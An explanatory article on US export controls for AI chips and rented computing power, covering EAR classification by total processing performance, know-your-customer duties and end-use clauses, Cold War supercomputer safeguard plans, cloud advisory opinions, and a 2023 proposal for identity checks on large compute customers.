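# Export-control duties for computing power: end-use terms in supply contracts and customer documentation

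## Export-control duties, end-use clauses and how computing power is measured

Export controls are laws that govern which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, who may receive them and what the recipients may do with them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls items with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR require a seller to know who will use a controlled item and for what, keep records that prove it, and in many cases pass conditions on to the buyer. BIS has applied these duties to advanced AI chips since 2022 and, since 19 November 2026, to large amounts of computing power that foreign data centers rent to companies from China and other restricted countries.

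The extension to rented computing was a response to a fairly simple arrangement. Suppose that in 2024 an American supplier sells servers containing Nvidia H100 chips, which are widely used for AI, to a data center operator in Malaysia. The chips need no license for Malaysia at that time, the operator is a real business, and the servers never leave its racks. The operator then rents them over the internet to a company headquartered in China. That company could not have bought the chips without a license, because BIS requires one whenever advanced chips are for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR, which includes China). BIS (2026) repeated this requirement in guidance of 31 May.

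Arrangements of this kind were common enough to show up in trade figures. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank among the top ten importers of AI chips as demand fell in China and rose in neighboring countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but renting was attractive because it looked lawful. BIS now maintains that some of these sales always needed a license. Following a controlled sale from the beginning helps show where the arrangement avoids the ordinary checks.

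### Classifying the chip

The supplier starts by classifying the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each controlled type of product has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them under 4A090. What puts a chip on the list is mostly its total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power:

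TPP = 2 × R × b

Here R is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers it is working on. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what an AI chip does all day. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. For one H100, working on 8-bit numbers at 989.5 trillion such operations per second:

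2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Multiplying by the bit length keeps chips comparable across number formats. A chip that handles 16-bit numbers at half the speed, 494.75 trillion operations per second, gets the same score of 15,832. BIS's older measure for computers, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, so it excludes the shorter formats that AI chips use for much of their work.

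In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold of ECCN 3A090.a at a TPP of 4,800, as Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) reports. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its "performance density", roughly its TPP divided by its area, reaches 5.92. BIS added this second test because a manufacturer could otherwise combine many small chips, each under the limit, to match the power of one restricted chip.

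For a group of chips, BIS uses aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' individual TPPs. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656, and a hundred such servers have 12,665,600, a little above the 12,000,000 at which the November 2026 rule on rented computing begins to apply. Aggregate TPP is calculated from manufacturers' performance claims and measures capacity regardless of how long it is used, so a customer who has a hundred servers for a week has access to the same aggregate TPP as one who has them for three years.

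### Destination, user and use

Classification alone seldom settles whether a sale needs a license. The country of destination, the end user (who will finally use the item) and the end use (what for) can each trigger the requirement, so the supplier has to check them too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* points out that the end-user and end-use controls in part 744 of the EAR can apply even to goods that are not on the Commerce Control List. For example, an ordinary component can need a license because of the factory that ordered it.

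The supplier next screens the parties by comparing their names with the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which includes BIS's Entity List of companies and institutions subject to special license requirements. BIS also encourages sellers to research new or unfamiliar customers thoroughly. In its advice to banks on goods going to Russia, BIS recommends also checking the customers' customers where appropriate.

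A name check catches only companies already on a list, so the supplier also asks the buyer for an end-user statement, a signed document that identifies the final user and use. The EAR prescribe forms for some transactions, including an end-user statement for China and a Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser. In the Malaysian sale, the operator would truthfully name itself as the end user and describe the use as "data center services" or something similar.

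### What a seller counts as knowing

How far a supplier may trust the customer's signature depends partly on what the supplier knows, as does much of the EAR. BIS's *Part 772* defines knowledge more broadly than everyday usage does. It includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about. Investigators can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. This standard, which targets willful blindness, has been in the EAR since 1996, according to a commentary published by NYU, and in American anti-bribery law since 1988, where it covers companies that pay an agent and deliberately avoid finding out whom the agent pays.

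BIS's "know your customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, sets out a procedure for applying the standard. The seller looks for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper user, use or destination. If there are none, the seller may rely on what the customer has said and has no general duty to check it. If the seller finds red flags, it must inquire and then reevaluate all the information. A seller that still has concerns must either drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, normally in a license application. A seller that goes ahead despite an unexplained red flag risks a finding that it "knew".

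BIS lists 29 examples of warning signs. Many are old and general: a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer offers cash for something very expensive that buyers normally finance, or a freight forwarder is named as the final destination. Others address particular forms of evasion. One describes a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, which may mean the listed company has reappeared under another name. Another covers orders through a distributor that leave the real owner or user uncertain, and notes that suppliers of advanced computing items would typically know who the user is. The last example also imposes a duty. A seller who knows that a foreign party has owners on the Entity List must determine what percentage they own or obtain any license those owners would require. BIS suspended that paragraph in November 2025, initially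 for one year.

BIS instructs companies, "Do not self-blind". A company must not avoid red flags by cutting off information that would reach it in the normal course of business, for instance by telling its sales force to steer customers away from the subject of end use. Such a policy gives no protection from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. If a salesperson hears that the buyer plans to ship the servers on to Shenzhen, BIS can impute that knowledge to the company, whether or not the salesperson told anyone. BIS therefore calls for procedures that bring such information to responsible senior officials, and a company without them also risks the charge of self-blinding.

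The whole procedure depends on the difference between avoiding information and never having received it. A seller may stop asking questions if the customer is plausible and the file contains no warning signs. This keeps ordinary trade moving, since few exporters could investigate every buyer from scratch. It also means that the checks work best against careless buyers, because a buyer who supplies a sensible business description, normal payment terms and a signed statement gives the seller no reason to look further.

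### The license and its conditions

The Malaysian sale needed no license in 2024. The same sale would need one now, because in November 2026 BIS extended the requirement to Malaysia and four other countries, except for recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent. BIS defines a license as authority it has issued for "an export, reexport, or other regulated activity". A reexport moves a controlled item from one foreign country to another. The EAR also regulate in-country transfers, in which an item's user or use changes within the same foreign country.

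Under section 750.7 of the EAR, a BIS license authorizes only the items, end uses and parties described in the application and any letters of explanation. For physical goods, it also limits quantity and value. Most licenses last four years, but BIS can revoke one at any time without notice. BIS relies on what the applicant has told it when granting a license. If the application or a supporting document contains a false or misleading representation, the license is void from the day of issue, and shipments already made under it are unauthorized. The applicant therefore has its own reasons to care whether the buyer's statement is accurate.

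The exporter who holds the license is responsible for its proper use and must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them. According to BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs*, this duty to inform is part of the standard wording on every license the agency issues. Some licenses also require the exporter to collect written acknowledgments. Conditions can also affect how the buyer deals with its own customers. Under a January 2026 BIS rule on certain chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, the recipient must run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

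The last step is record-keeping. The EAR's own numbered sequence is far longer than the one given here, and record-keeping and the control statements on shipping documents come after step 27, the electronic export filing. BIS's *Part 762* requires the parties to keep contracts, correspondence, notes, memoranda, financial records and end-user statements for five years. The five years run from the export, any known reexport, transfer or diversion of the item, or the end of the transaction, whichever is latest. (Diversion is the movement of an item to an unauthorized user, place or use.) If a supplier exports a server in 2024 and learns that someone diverted it in 2027, it must keep the records until 2032. Once an agency has asked for a record, the holder may not destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the five years have passed.

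### A duty to the state and a promise to a supplier

The obligations described so far are owed to the US government. They exist whether or not anyone has signed a contract, and they still apply to a chip after it goes abroad, so a data center in Malaysia can violate the EAR even if it has never dealt with BIS. The government can respond to violations with measures such as fines, the loss of a license or prosecution.

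An end-use clause is a contract term that limits how, where or for whom the buyer may use what the supplier delivers. The buyer makes this promise to the supplier, and BIS is not a party to it. The supplier can enforce it as a private party by suing for damages or, if the contract allows, by ending deliveries and support.

An end-use clause helps a supplier meet the export-control duties that depend on someone else's conduct. The supplier has to communicate license conditions in writing, and a contract is a natural place to do so. It also needs information about users that only the buyer has, and a clause can require the buyer to provide it. Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier that sends covered chips to a data center without a license must also inform the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's authorization, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access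 to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A data center that has signed to acknowledge this notice will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know about the requirement.

When an item becomes exportable without a license, BIS releases both the exporter and the foreign recipient from the old license conditions, but a contractual promise in the same words continues until the contract ends it. A signed end-use clause also does not discharge the supplier's export-control duty, so a supplier that has the clause and an unresolved red flag is in much the same position as one with the red flag alone.

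### From chip designer to remote customer

Several companies usually stand between the first seller of computing power and the final user. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, a foundry manufactures it, and a packaging and testing company may finish it. A server maker builds the chip into a machine, and a data center operator installs the machine and supplies power and cooling. The operator may rent capacity directly to customers or sell it in bulk to a cloud reseller, which divides it among its own customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November 2026 rule places new compliance burdens on companies at nearly all of these stages.

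Each company in the supply chain tends to know only the companies it deals with directly. The foundry knows the designer, the server maker knows the data center, and the reseller may be the only one that knows the customer. A foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR remains so when it is built into a server. But the paperwork that travels with the hardware goes only as far as the data center.

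Beyond that point the customer has what lawyers call remote access, meaning it uses chips in someone else's building without possessing them. This is usually sold as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a provider rents out processing, storage or networks and customers run their own software on them. In an ordinary sale, the company that possesses a machine is generally the one that uses it, so a seller who establishes where the machine went and who has it knows most of what the controls are meant to reveal. With rented computing power, the Malaysian operator possesses the servers while the company in China decides what they compute. An inspector could confirm every serial number on site without learning who uses the servers. The user can also change within minutes, long after the sale and with no shipment to prompt a new check, and one server can work for several customers at once.

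The EAR developed around the movement of items, and for years BIS interpreted them that way. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency had advised that providing computing capacity was not itself subject to the EAR, because the provider ships or transmits nothing controlled to the user. Even the one red flag in the know-your-customer guidance written for IaaS providers concerned the export of an item. Under it, a provider helping certain foreign customers train advanced AI models was to ask whether the customer intended to export the finished model, since the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) were then a controlled item themselves. The November 2026 rule removed that control on weights.

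## Supercomputers exported under safeguard plans, 1980s to 2000s

The US government once closely supervised how some exported computers were used, even if BIS built its rules around shipments. From the 1980s, supercomputer buyers in countries that worried US officials had to agree to a safeguard plan, which became a condition of the export license. The plan limited what the machine would compute and who could log in, and set out when inspectors could visit.

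Nuclear weapons were the main concern. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress, explains that a country with data from past nuclear tests can use powerful computers to replace some or all further tests with simulations. The same computer can forecast the weather, so no one could tell from an order alone what the buyer wanted it for.

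### The arrangement with Japan

In the early 1980s the United States and Japan were the two main makers of supercomputers. Western governments already restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, but its rules did not cover sales to India or Israel. In 1984 Washington and Tokyo agreed to coordinate supercomputer sales to other countries. The United States relied on informal guidelines and negotiations between manufacturers and a working group led by the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998). American companies complained that Japan enforced its side more loosely and let Japanese companies sell in markets closed to American ones.

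The two governments revised the arrangement several times. After talks in June 1991, the White House press secretary, Marlin Fitzwater (1991), announced that any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) would count as a supercomputer. Buyers in countries of concern, such as those that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would have to accept strict safeguards, and the two governments would consult before each sale. MTOPS, like TPP today, was a maximum speed calculated from the hardware, so it only roughly indicated how fast a machine would run a given program.

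Johnston judges that the system worked until the mid to late 1980s, largely for practical reasons. Early supercomputers were very big and needed years of support from their manufacturers, who built few of them. This made it hard to acquire one secretly and harder to keep it running.

### A Cray for the monsoon

India, which had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, wanted American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* describes a year of deadlock before negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986. One machine cost $15 million, and India was asking for at least two.

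The U.S. and Indian governments signed agreements in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports that one covered the sale and another set guidelines for future computer exports to India. A minister told India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1987), that the United States would release the Cray X-MP/14 but did not consider the larger X-MP/24 "releasable". Asked why India was accepting an inferior computer, the minister said that the smaller model met the country's needs and used identical processors. India's weather center, the NCMRWF, received a machine with one processor and four million words of memory, and dedicated it on 25 March 1989.

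The terms were intrusive. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* that the computer stayed under direct American security until 1994, and that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. Nearly a decade after the installation, Business Standard reported that Cray was still maintaining the center's machine under the deal between the two governments.

Cray officials maintained that the safeguards worked. According to *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), they cited Indian press reports complaining of "American highhandedness" because aeronautical engineers could not get access to the computer. These reports are decent evidence that the guards turned away outsiders who asked openly, but much weaker evidence about whether an approved user could have run an unapproved program.

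Cray applied for another license to export to India in 1990, but the deal collapsed in 1993 after India had developed its own supercomputer, which it then marketed in competition with Cray. Johnston reports that a US Chamber of Commerce official called the case "a horror story", while supporters of the controls argued that the delay had held back India's covert nuclear weapons work. Both could be right, since a control can slow a weapons program and also create a competitor.

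### What a safeguard plan could require

*Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (BIS since 2002), contains a full list of 36 numbered safeguard conditions, from which officials chose for each license. The 2001 text of the Export Administration Regulations' *Control Policy* has the same list in Supplement No. 3 to part 742. The buyer signed the safeguard plan, and the buyer's government certified it and promised to tell the United States about developments such as a change of ownership. Banks, insurers and reservation systems usually qualified for a lighter set of conditions.

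The table compares the 1996 list with BIS's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)*, which uses the performance measure that BIS adopted in 2006.

| Subject | Conditions available in 1996 | Later standard plan |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Only activities approved on the license; only software that supports them ships with the machine | Only approved activities, with an explicit ban on nuclear, chemical, biological and missile work |
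| Usage logs | Daily inspection; at least one year of records | Inspection as needed; at least two years of records |
| Remote users | Generally no terminals outside the facility without authorization | No remote computational access without authorization |
| Security staff | The buyer's staff, guided by the exporter's representatives | The buyer's staff |
| Independent audit | Every quarter, by a consultant approved by both governments and paid by the buyer | None |
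| US inspection | At least once a year, on short notice | On short notice |

Some of the 1996 conditions governed how users wrote and ran programs. Users could write and edit programs in a "development mode", in which their work was open to inspection. Before they could run a program with the machine's full resources, security staff and the exporter's representatives had to certify that it fitted the approved use, and users could not alter it afterwards. The operating system recorded how each certified job ran and built up a statistical profile, so a weather model that began to behave like a different kind of program would, in principle, have stood out. Staff could also stop a job partway through and examine its output.

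If a license allowed remote terminals, each needed physical security equivalent to that of the main facility, a dedicated line and tight limits on computing resources. Security staff had to validate the user's password and identity before every connection. Another condition prohibited any work on behalf of nationals of embargoed countries such as Iran or North Korea, so it covered permitted operators who computed for someone else. The Malaysian data center does roughly this for its Chinese customer.

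By the early 2000s, BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* required applicants to state where remote users were and whether they would have full or limited access. If they had full access, each remote site might need its own signed addendum to the safeguard plan. The sample plan defines computational access as "the ability to create, load, or execute a program", which excludes a bank clerk who enters transactions into an approved program. About 90% of licenses for the countries concerned came with the standard plan.

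The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* reports that American agencies split over selling a Cray to Israel. One official opposed the sale because of the large network involved, arguing that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". The Energy Department eventually supported the Cray but opposed some smaller machines in the same round of applications. It reasoned that university scientists who wanted to work on a bomb were less likely to be caught if they used a small computer of their own.

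All these duties applied only to computers exported under a license. The performance threshold was therefore very important, because a computer that could be exported without a license had no safeguard plan and so no limits of this kind on remote users.

### Country tiers and a sale to Chelyabinsk-70

The 1996 rule sorted the world into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a license |
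|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | Never, in general |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, Malaysia, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related users or uses; above 7,000 for everyone |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | For almost any computer, and officials generally refused |

In tier 3, a 5,000-MTOPS computer needed a license if it was going to a Russian weapons laboratory but not if it was going to a Russian bank, so the exporter had to work out which kind of customer it had. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, now called the Government Accountability Office, pointed out in *Export Controls* (1998) that telling civilian from military users in a country such as China could take information that only the US government had. Meanwhile, computer export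 licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that the ministry had obtained several American high-performance computers. Silicon Graphics, which had recently bought Cray Research, had sold them without a license to the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, a nuclear weapons laboratory also known as Chelyabinsk-70. Press reports put the computers at about 4,500 MTOPS, so the sale was illegal only because the customer was not civilian.

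According to Johnston, Silicon Graphics explained that Russian officials had said the computers were for "environmental science". The head of the company admitted to serious errors of judgment but said it had not known who the customer really was. The company could easily have found out from public sources. A directory of Russian defense businesses that the Commerce Department had published in 1995 listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility, and the institute's own website described its work on nuclear explosives. Silicon Graphics apparently did not check the stated end use, which was plausible, against this information.

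Another weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the license requirement. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that, after two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the computers to a commercial computing center in the same town. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of violating US export laws and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

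### The 1997 law and the audits

Congress took back part of the decision from exporters in the defense authorization act of November 1997, which required them to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, even for a civilian customer. Commerce circulated each notice to the Defense, State and Energy departments and the arms control agency. If any agency objected within 10 days, the exporter had to apply for a license. The law also required a post-shipment verification of every such computer, meaning a visit to confirm where it was and, as far as practical, how the customer was using it.

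GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that exporters submitted 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999. The agencies allowed 828 exports and objected to 101, and Commerce returned the other nine notices as incomplete. Of the 101 license applications that followed, Commerce approved 16, denied 6 and returned 79 without action, which in effect blocked those sales. Some exporters then substituted computers below 2,000 MTOPS.

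Agencies objected to about one notice in nine. Exporters had believed that these customers were civilian, so the objections suggest that their screening had missed a good deal. However, an objection showed only that an agency saw a risk. Some objections resulted from the sanctions that the United States imposed on India after its 1998 nuclear tests, and had little to do with how well the exporter had checked the customer.

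Exporters had shipped 390 of these computers in the law's first year, and Commerce had completed visits to check 104 of them, or 27%. Of the 286 it had not checked, 187 were in China. The Chinese government had not allowed such visits before June 1998. The agreement it made that month did not cover many of the earlier sales, and Commerce considered it futile to ask about those.

All 104 completed checks were favorable, meaning an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the export terms. This isn't very reassuring, because many of the missing checks were in one country that had restricted access. One of the incomplete checks found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

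Johnson (2000), testifying for GAO, told a Senate committee that the inspections could detect and deter physical diversion but did not verify end use. Officers had instructions to record the serial number, ask who had remote access and consider whether the security seemed too strict for a commercial building. But they saw the computer for only an hour or so and had to infer what it did the rest of the year. Most of these computers had been exported without a license, so often no safeguard plan required the owner to keep logs that might have helped. By January 2002 the backlog was about 700 inspections, some for computers that were no longer advanced enough to control.

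### Why the controls loosened

That backlog reflected how quickly the thresholds went out of date. The limit above which every tier 3 customer needed a license was 7,000 MTOPS in 1996. It rose to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the last figure matched the performance of a popular type of server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. By 2004 most new desktop computers had between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limits exporting many of them to any buyer in China would have required a license.

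A 1995 study by Seymour Goodman and colleagues at Stanford University gave the government its main argument for loosening export controls on computers. They argued that officials' ability to control a computer depends on six things: its power, how easily users can upgrade it, its size, how many units exist, whether the maker sells directly or through resellers, and the price of an entry-level system. They expected a model to become uncontrollable about two years after it went on open sale, partly because the maker would lose track of used machines. In a 1998 report, GAO criticized the study for lacking evidence and found that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

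The study's argument about clusters, in which many ordinary computers work together on one problem, was stronger. A buyer could order several machines below the threshold and link them, or add processors later without telling the maker. An early example comes from India. Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) reports that a government laboratory in Bangalore was building a parallel computer as a substitute for the weather center's Cray. Its designer put the cost at 5 million rupees, compared with 200 million for the Cray, for the same computing power. However, when GAO asked agencies whether countries of concern had illegally boosted American machines, the agencies provided no evidence that they had. Clustering clearly weakened the rules in principle, but it is less clear how often anyone used it to evade them.

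Commercial pressure also influenced the controls. The Council on Competitiveness, a pro-trade group, estimated that American companies lost $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs because of the controls that remained after a first loosening in 1993. Johnson testified that the government later raised the thresholds based on what manufacturers expected to mass-produce rather than on actual sales.

In April 2006, BIS replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance and removed the EAR's separate section on high-performance computers (*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, Federal Register, 2006).

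### How far the same reasons apply to AI chips

A fixed TPP limit also ages, because it will cover cheaper products with each new generation of chips. But the processors that overtook the thresholds of the 1990s were meant for desktops and office servers, which no government could license one by one. An H100 is costly data-center equipment, so BIS can hold its threshold for longer before it interferes with the trade in ordinary computers.

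Clustering is even more important now, because an AI data center is itself a cluster. BIS now controls individual chips instead of treating the single machine as the main unit, so a buyer gains nothing by dividing a large system into small servers. It also uses aggregate TPP to count the chips together. Chip controls would have done little to restrict the clusters of the 1990s, which used the same processors as ordinary office computers.

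The size and number of AI chips seem to make them harder to safeguard than the old supercomputers. A server is far easier to move than a Cray, and a data center can usually run one without the manufacturer's staff on site. The Stanford team thought that tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. About 758 H100s reach the threshold of the November 2026 rule, so even the smallest data center the rule covers may be within that range.

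In August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations' *Unique Application and Submission Requirements* still required a signed safeguard plan with any license application to send a high-performance computer to a tier 3 country. That document's next paragraphs, on AI chips, required a purchase order and the total TPP but did not mention a safeguard plan.

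## Rented computing outside the rules, and proposals to identify cloud customers, 2009 to 2024

A few limits on remote use remained after the supercomputer controls loosened, and in October 2008 a company asked BIS how those limits applied to cloud computing. Its letter described providers that rented out computing capacity over the internet and could not see which programs their customers ran. BIS replied on 13 January 2009 with an advisory opinion, a letter explaining how the agency would apply its rules to the facts a company has described. The opinion's reasoning largely explains why the Malaysian data center could rent to a Chinese company in 2024 without anyone applying for a license.

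### The advisory opinions of 2009 to 2014

BIS accepted that renting out computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider did not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the customer. The provider would be exporting only if it also sent the customer something controlled, such as certain software or unpublished technical instructions. Otherwise, it did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

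The opinion left the results of the customer's work without a clear exporter. Suppose an engineer in Brazil runs a simulation on a rented American server and downloads the output. BIS reasoned that the provider is not normally the exporter of that data, because the engineer gets the main benefit from sending it. But the engineer cannot be the exporter, since the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States.

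Section 744.6 of the EAR did restrict cloud providers. It requires Americans to get a license for any service they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Know" has the EAR's broad meaning here, but a provider that cannot see its customers' programs and does not have to ask where those customers come from will seldom know enough to need a license.

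The company had also asked about License Exception APP, which let exporters send some powerful computers abroad without a license. One condition was that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use the computers in person or remotely. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud where no one could tell which of several machines was running a customer's work. Under a safeguard plan, an operator that could not keep track of its remote users was not supposed to allow remote access, but in 2009 BIS treated the same inability as a reason to lift the restriction.

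The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed its reasoning twice. In January 2011 it addressed cloud companies' foreign employees. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States normally counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but BIS said that a provider does not make a deemed export when its foreign network staff can see technology that a customer has stored. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014) dealt with software that customers use online without downloading it. The foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so the software is never exported. Foreign government agencies could therefore use certain restricted encryption software on a US server without a license.

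DeButts (2014) concluded that the third opinion completed the explanation of how companies could legally offer cloud services abroad without export authorization. According to Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011), the first two opinions had made the user, not the provider, responsible for compliance. This makes sense for a manufacturer that stores controlled designs in the cloud, because the manufacturer knows what they are. It doesn't help with a customer that only wants to use powerful chips, because that customer has nothing to export.

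### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS began to require a license for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule at first covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections. BIS announced a second rule in October 2023, which took effect on 17 November. It replaced the test of connection speed with tests of TPP and performance density, and extended the license requirement to many more countries.

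The 2023 rule also covered chips going to other countries if they were "for an entity" that was headquartered in China or another restricted country, or whose ultimate parent was. A Chinese company could no longer get around the rule by having a Malaysian subsidiary buy the chips. It was less clear whether the wording covered sales to a Malaysian company that used the chips in its own data center and rented them to a Chinese customer, though BIS argued in 2026 that it had covered some such sales.

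In 2023, few people seem to have read the controls as prohibiting access to the chips through the cloud. That December, Heim and Egan (2023) told BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that the controls did not prohibit Chinese companies from using the chips through a cloud provider. They were responding to BIS's request for comments on how to address access through IaaS providers, which suggests the agency didn't think its new rule had settled the matter. Some members of Congress wanted to close the gap, and a House bill of July 2023 would have prohibited support for remote use of the chips by companies in China or Macau.

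Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Janet Egan, a graduate student at the Harvard Kennedy School, opposed a general ban. They argued that a ban would make American cloud companies lose market share and encourage China to develop its own chips or rent elsewhere. They wanted the government to first find out who was using large amounts of computing power.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

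Two months earlier, Egan and Heim (2023) had set out how this might work in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The scheme would cover providers with enough AI chips to train the most advanced models, mainly large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Egan and Heim left open whether it should also cover technology companies that use their own chips. It would apply to customers based on how much computing they used, whatever their nationality, because Egan and Heim were also concerned about dangerous AI models that American companies might develop.

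Heim and Egan proposed to measure use by the total number of computing operations, with a threshold at about the number needed to train GPT-4, one of the leading models of 2023. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate the maximum number of operations a customer could have run from its bill, without looking at its data. In their December comment, Heim and Egan supported a threshold of 10^26 operations, which President Biden had included in an executive order in October.

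It takes a lot of chips to reach that number. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers can perform 989.5 trillion operations per second, with multiplications and additions counted separately. Heim and Egan assumed that a training run achieves 40% of this speed, or about 3.96 × 10^14 operations per second. The time needed is then:

10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^14) ≈ 2.53 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

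At 40% utilization and an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, performing 10^26 operations on H100s would cost about $350 million. Finishing in 60 days would take more than 48,000 chips. The November 2026 rule's threshold is based on computing capacity rather than work done over time, and it begins to apply at about 758 H100s. At the same utilization, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

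A provider would have to establish a customer's legal identity before the customer crossed the threshold. Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number, and the names of directors and senior managers. For beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, it also includes dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers. The provider would check these details against official registers, ask in general terms what the computing was for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer was subletting it to. Egan and Heim also suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

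Providers would also have to tell the government about any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile, even if it passed the identity check. Such a customer might be on the Entity List, have unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern, or ask for far more computing than the most advanced models normally need. Most of these customers could continue while officials looked into them. Egan and Heim wanted BIS to prohibit above-threshold computing only for Entity List companies without a license. An unlisted Chinese AI company could therefore have gone on renting, at least until the government saw a reason to stop it.

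Egan and Heim modeled the scheme on banking because American banks already do most of what it requires. Laws against money laundering require banks to identify customers and their beneficial owners, investigate riskier customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. A company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing will usually have given its bank much of the same information, so collecting it again should not be difficult.

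Egan and Heim write that banks' compliance with reporting requirements was low from 1972 to 1985, when a $500,000 penalty for the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Customers also learned to split large transactions into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could likewise divide its work among several cloud companies.

The comparison with banking is weaker for monitoring what the customer is doing. A bank can see how much money moves and where it goes, whereas a cloud provider sees chip-hours. Some providers also offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data. Egan and Heim admit that a customer's stated purpose would be difficult to verify.

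In an appendix, Heim and Egan suggest some indirect signs that might well distinguish training a model from everyday use. Training a large model takes thousands of closely connected chips that exchange a lot of data with each other and comparatively little with the outside world. A model serving the public sends answers to many different internet addresses and has quiet periods at night. These signs would not show whether a model was for a shopping site or an army.

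### Controlling chips and controlling access

Heim and Egan's main argument to BIS was that a government can control rented computing more precisely than exported chips. The table summarizes their comparison.

| What a government may want to control | Exported chips | Cloud access |
|---|---|---|
| Country | The first destination, but not directly where the chips go afterwards | Providers can restrict access by location or jurisdiction if they check users well enough |
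| User | Only at the first sale | Possible, with continuing identity checks |
| Use | None once the chips are sold | Possible, because the amount of computing indicates the size of the project |
| Later changes | None once the chips are exported | High, because the provider can limit or end access at any time |

The last row is the most persuasive. A provider can cut off a customer in an afternoon, but no one can recall a chip that is already in a warehouse in Shenzhen. A customer who rents also has no hardware to add to a larger system at home.

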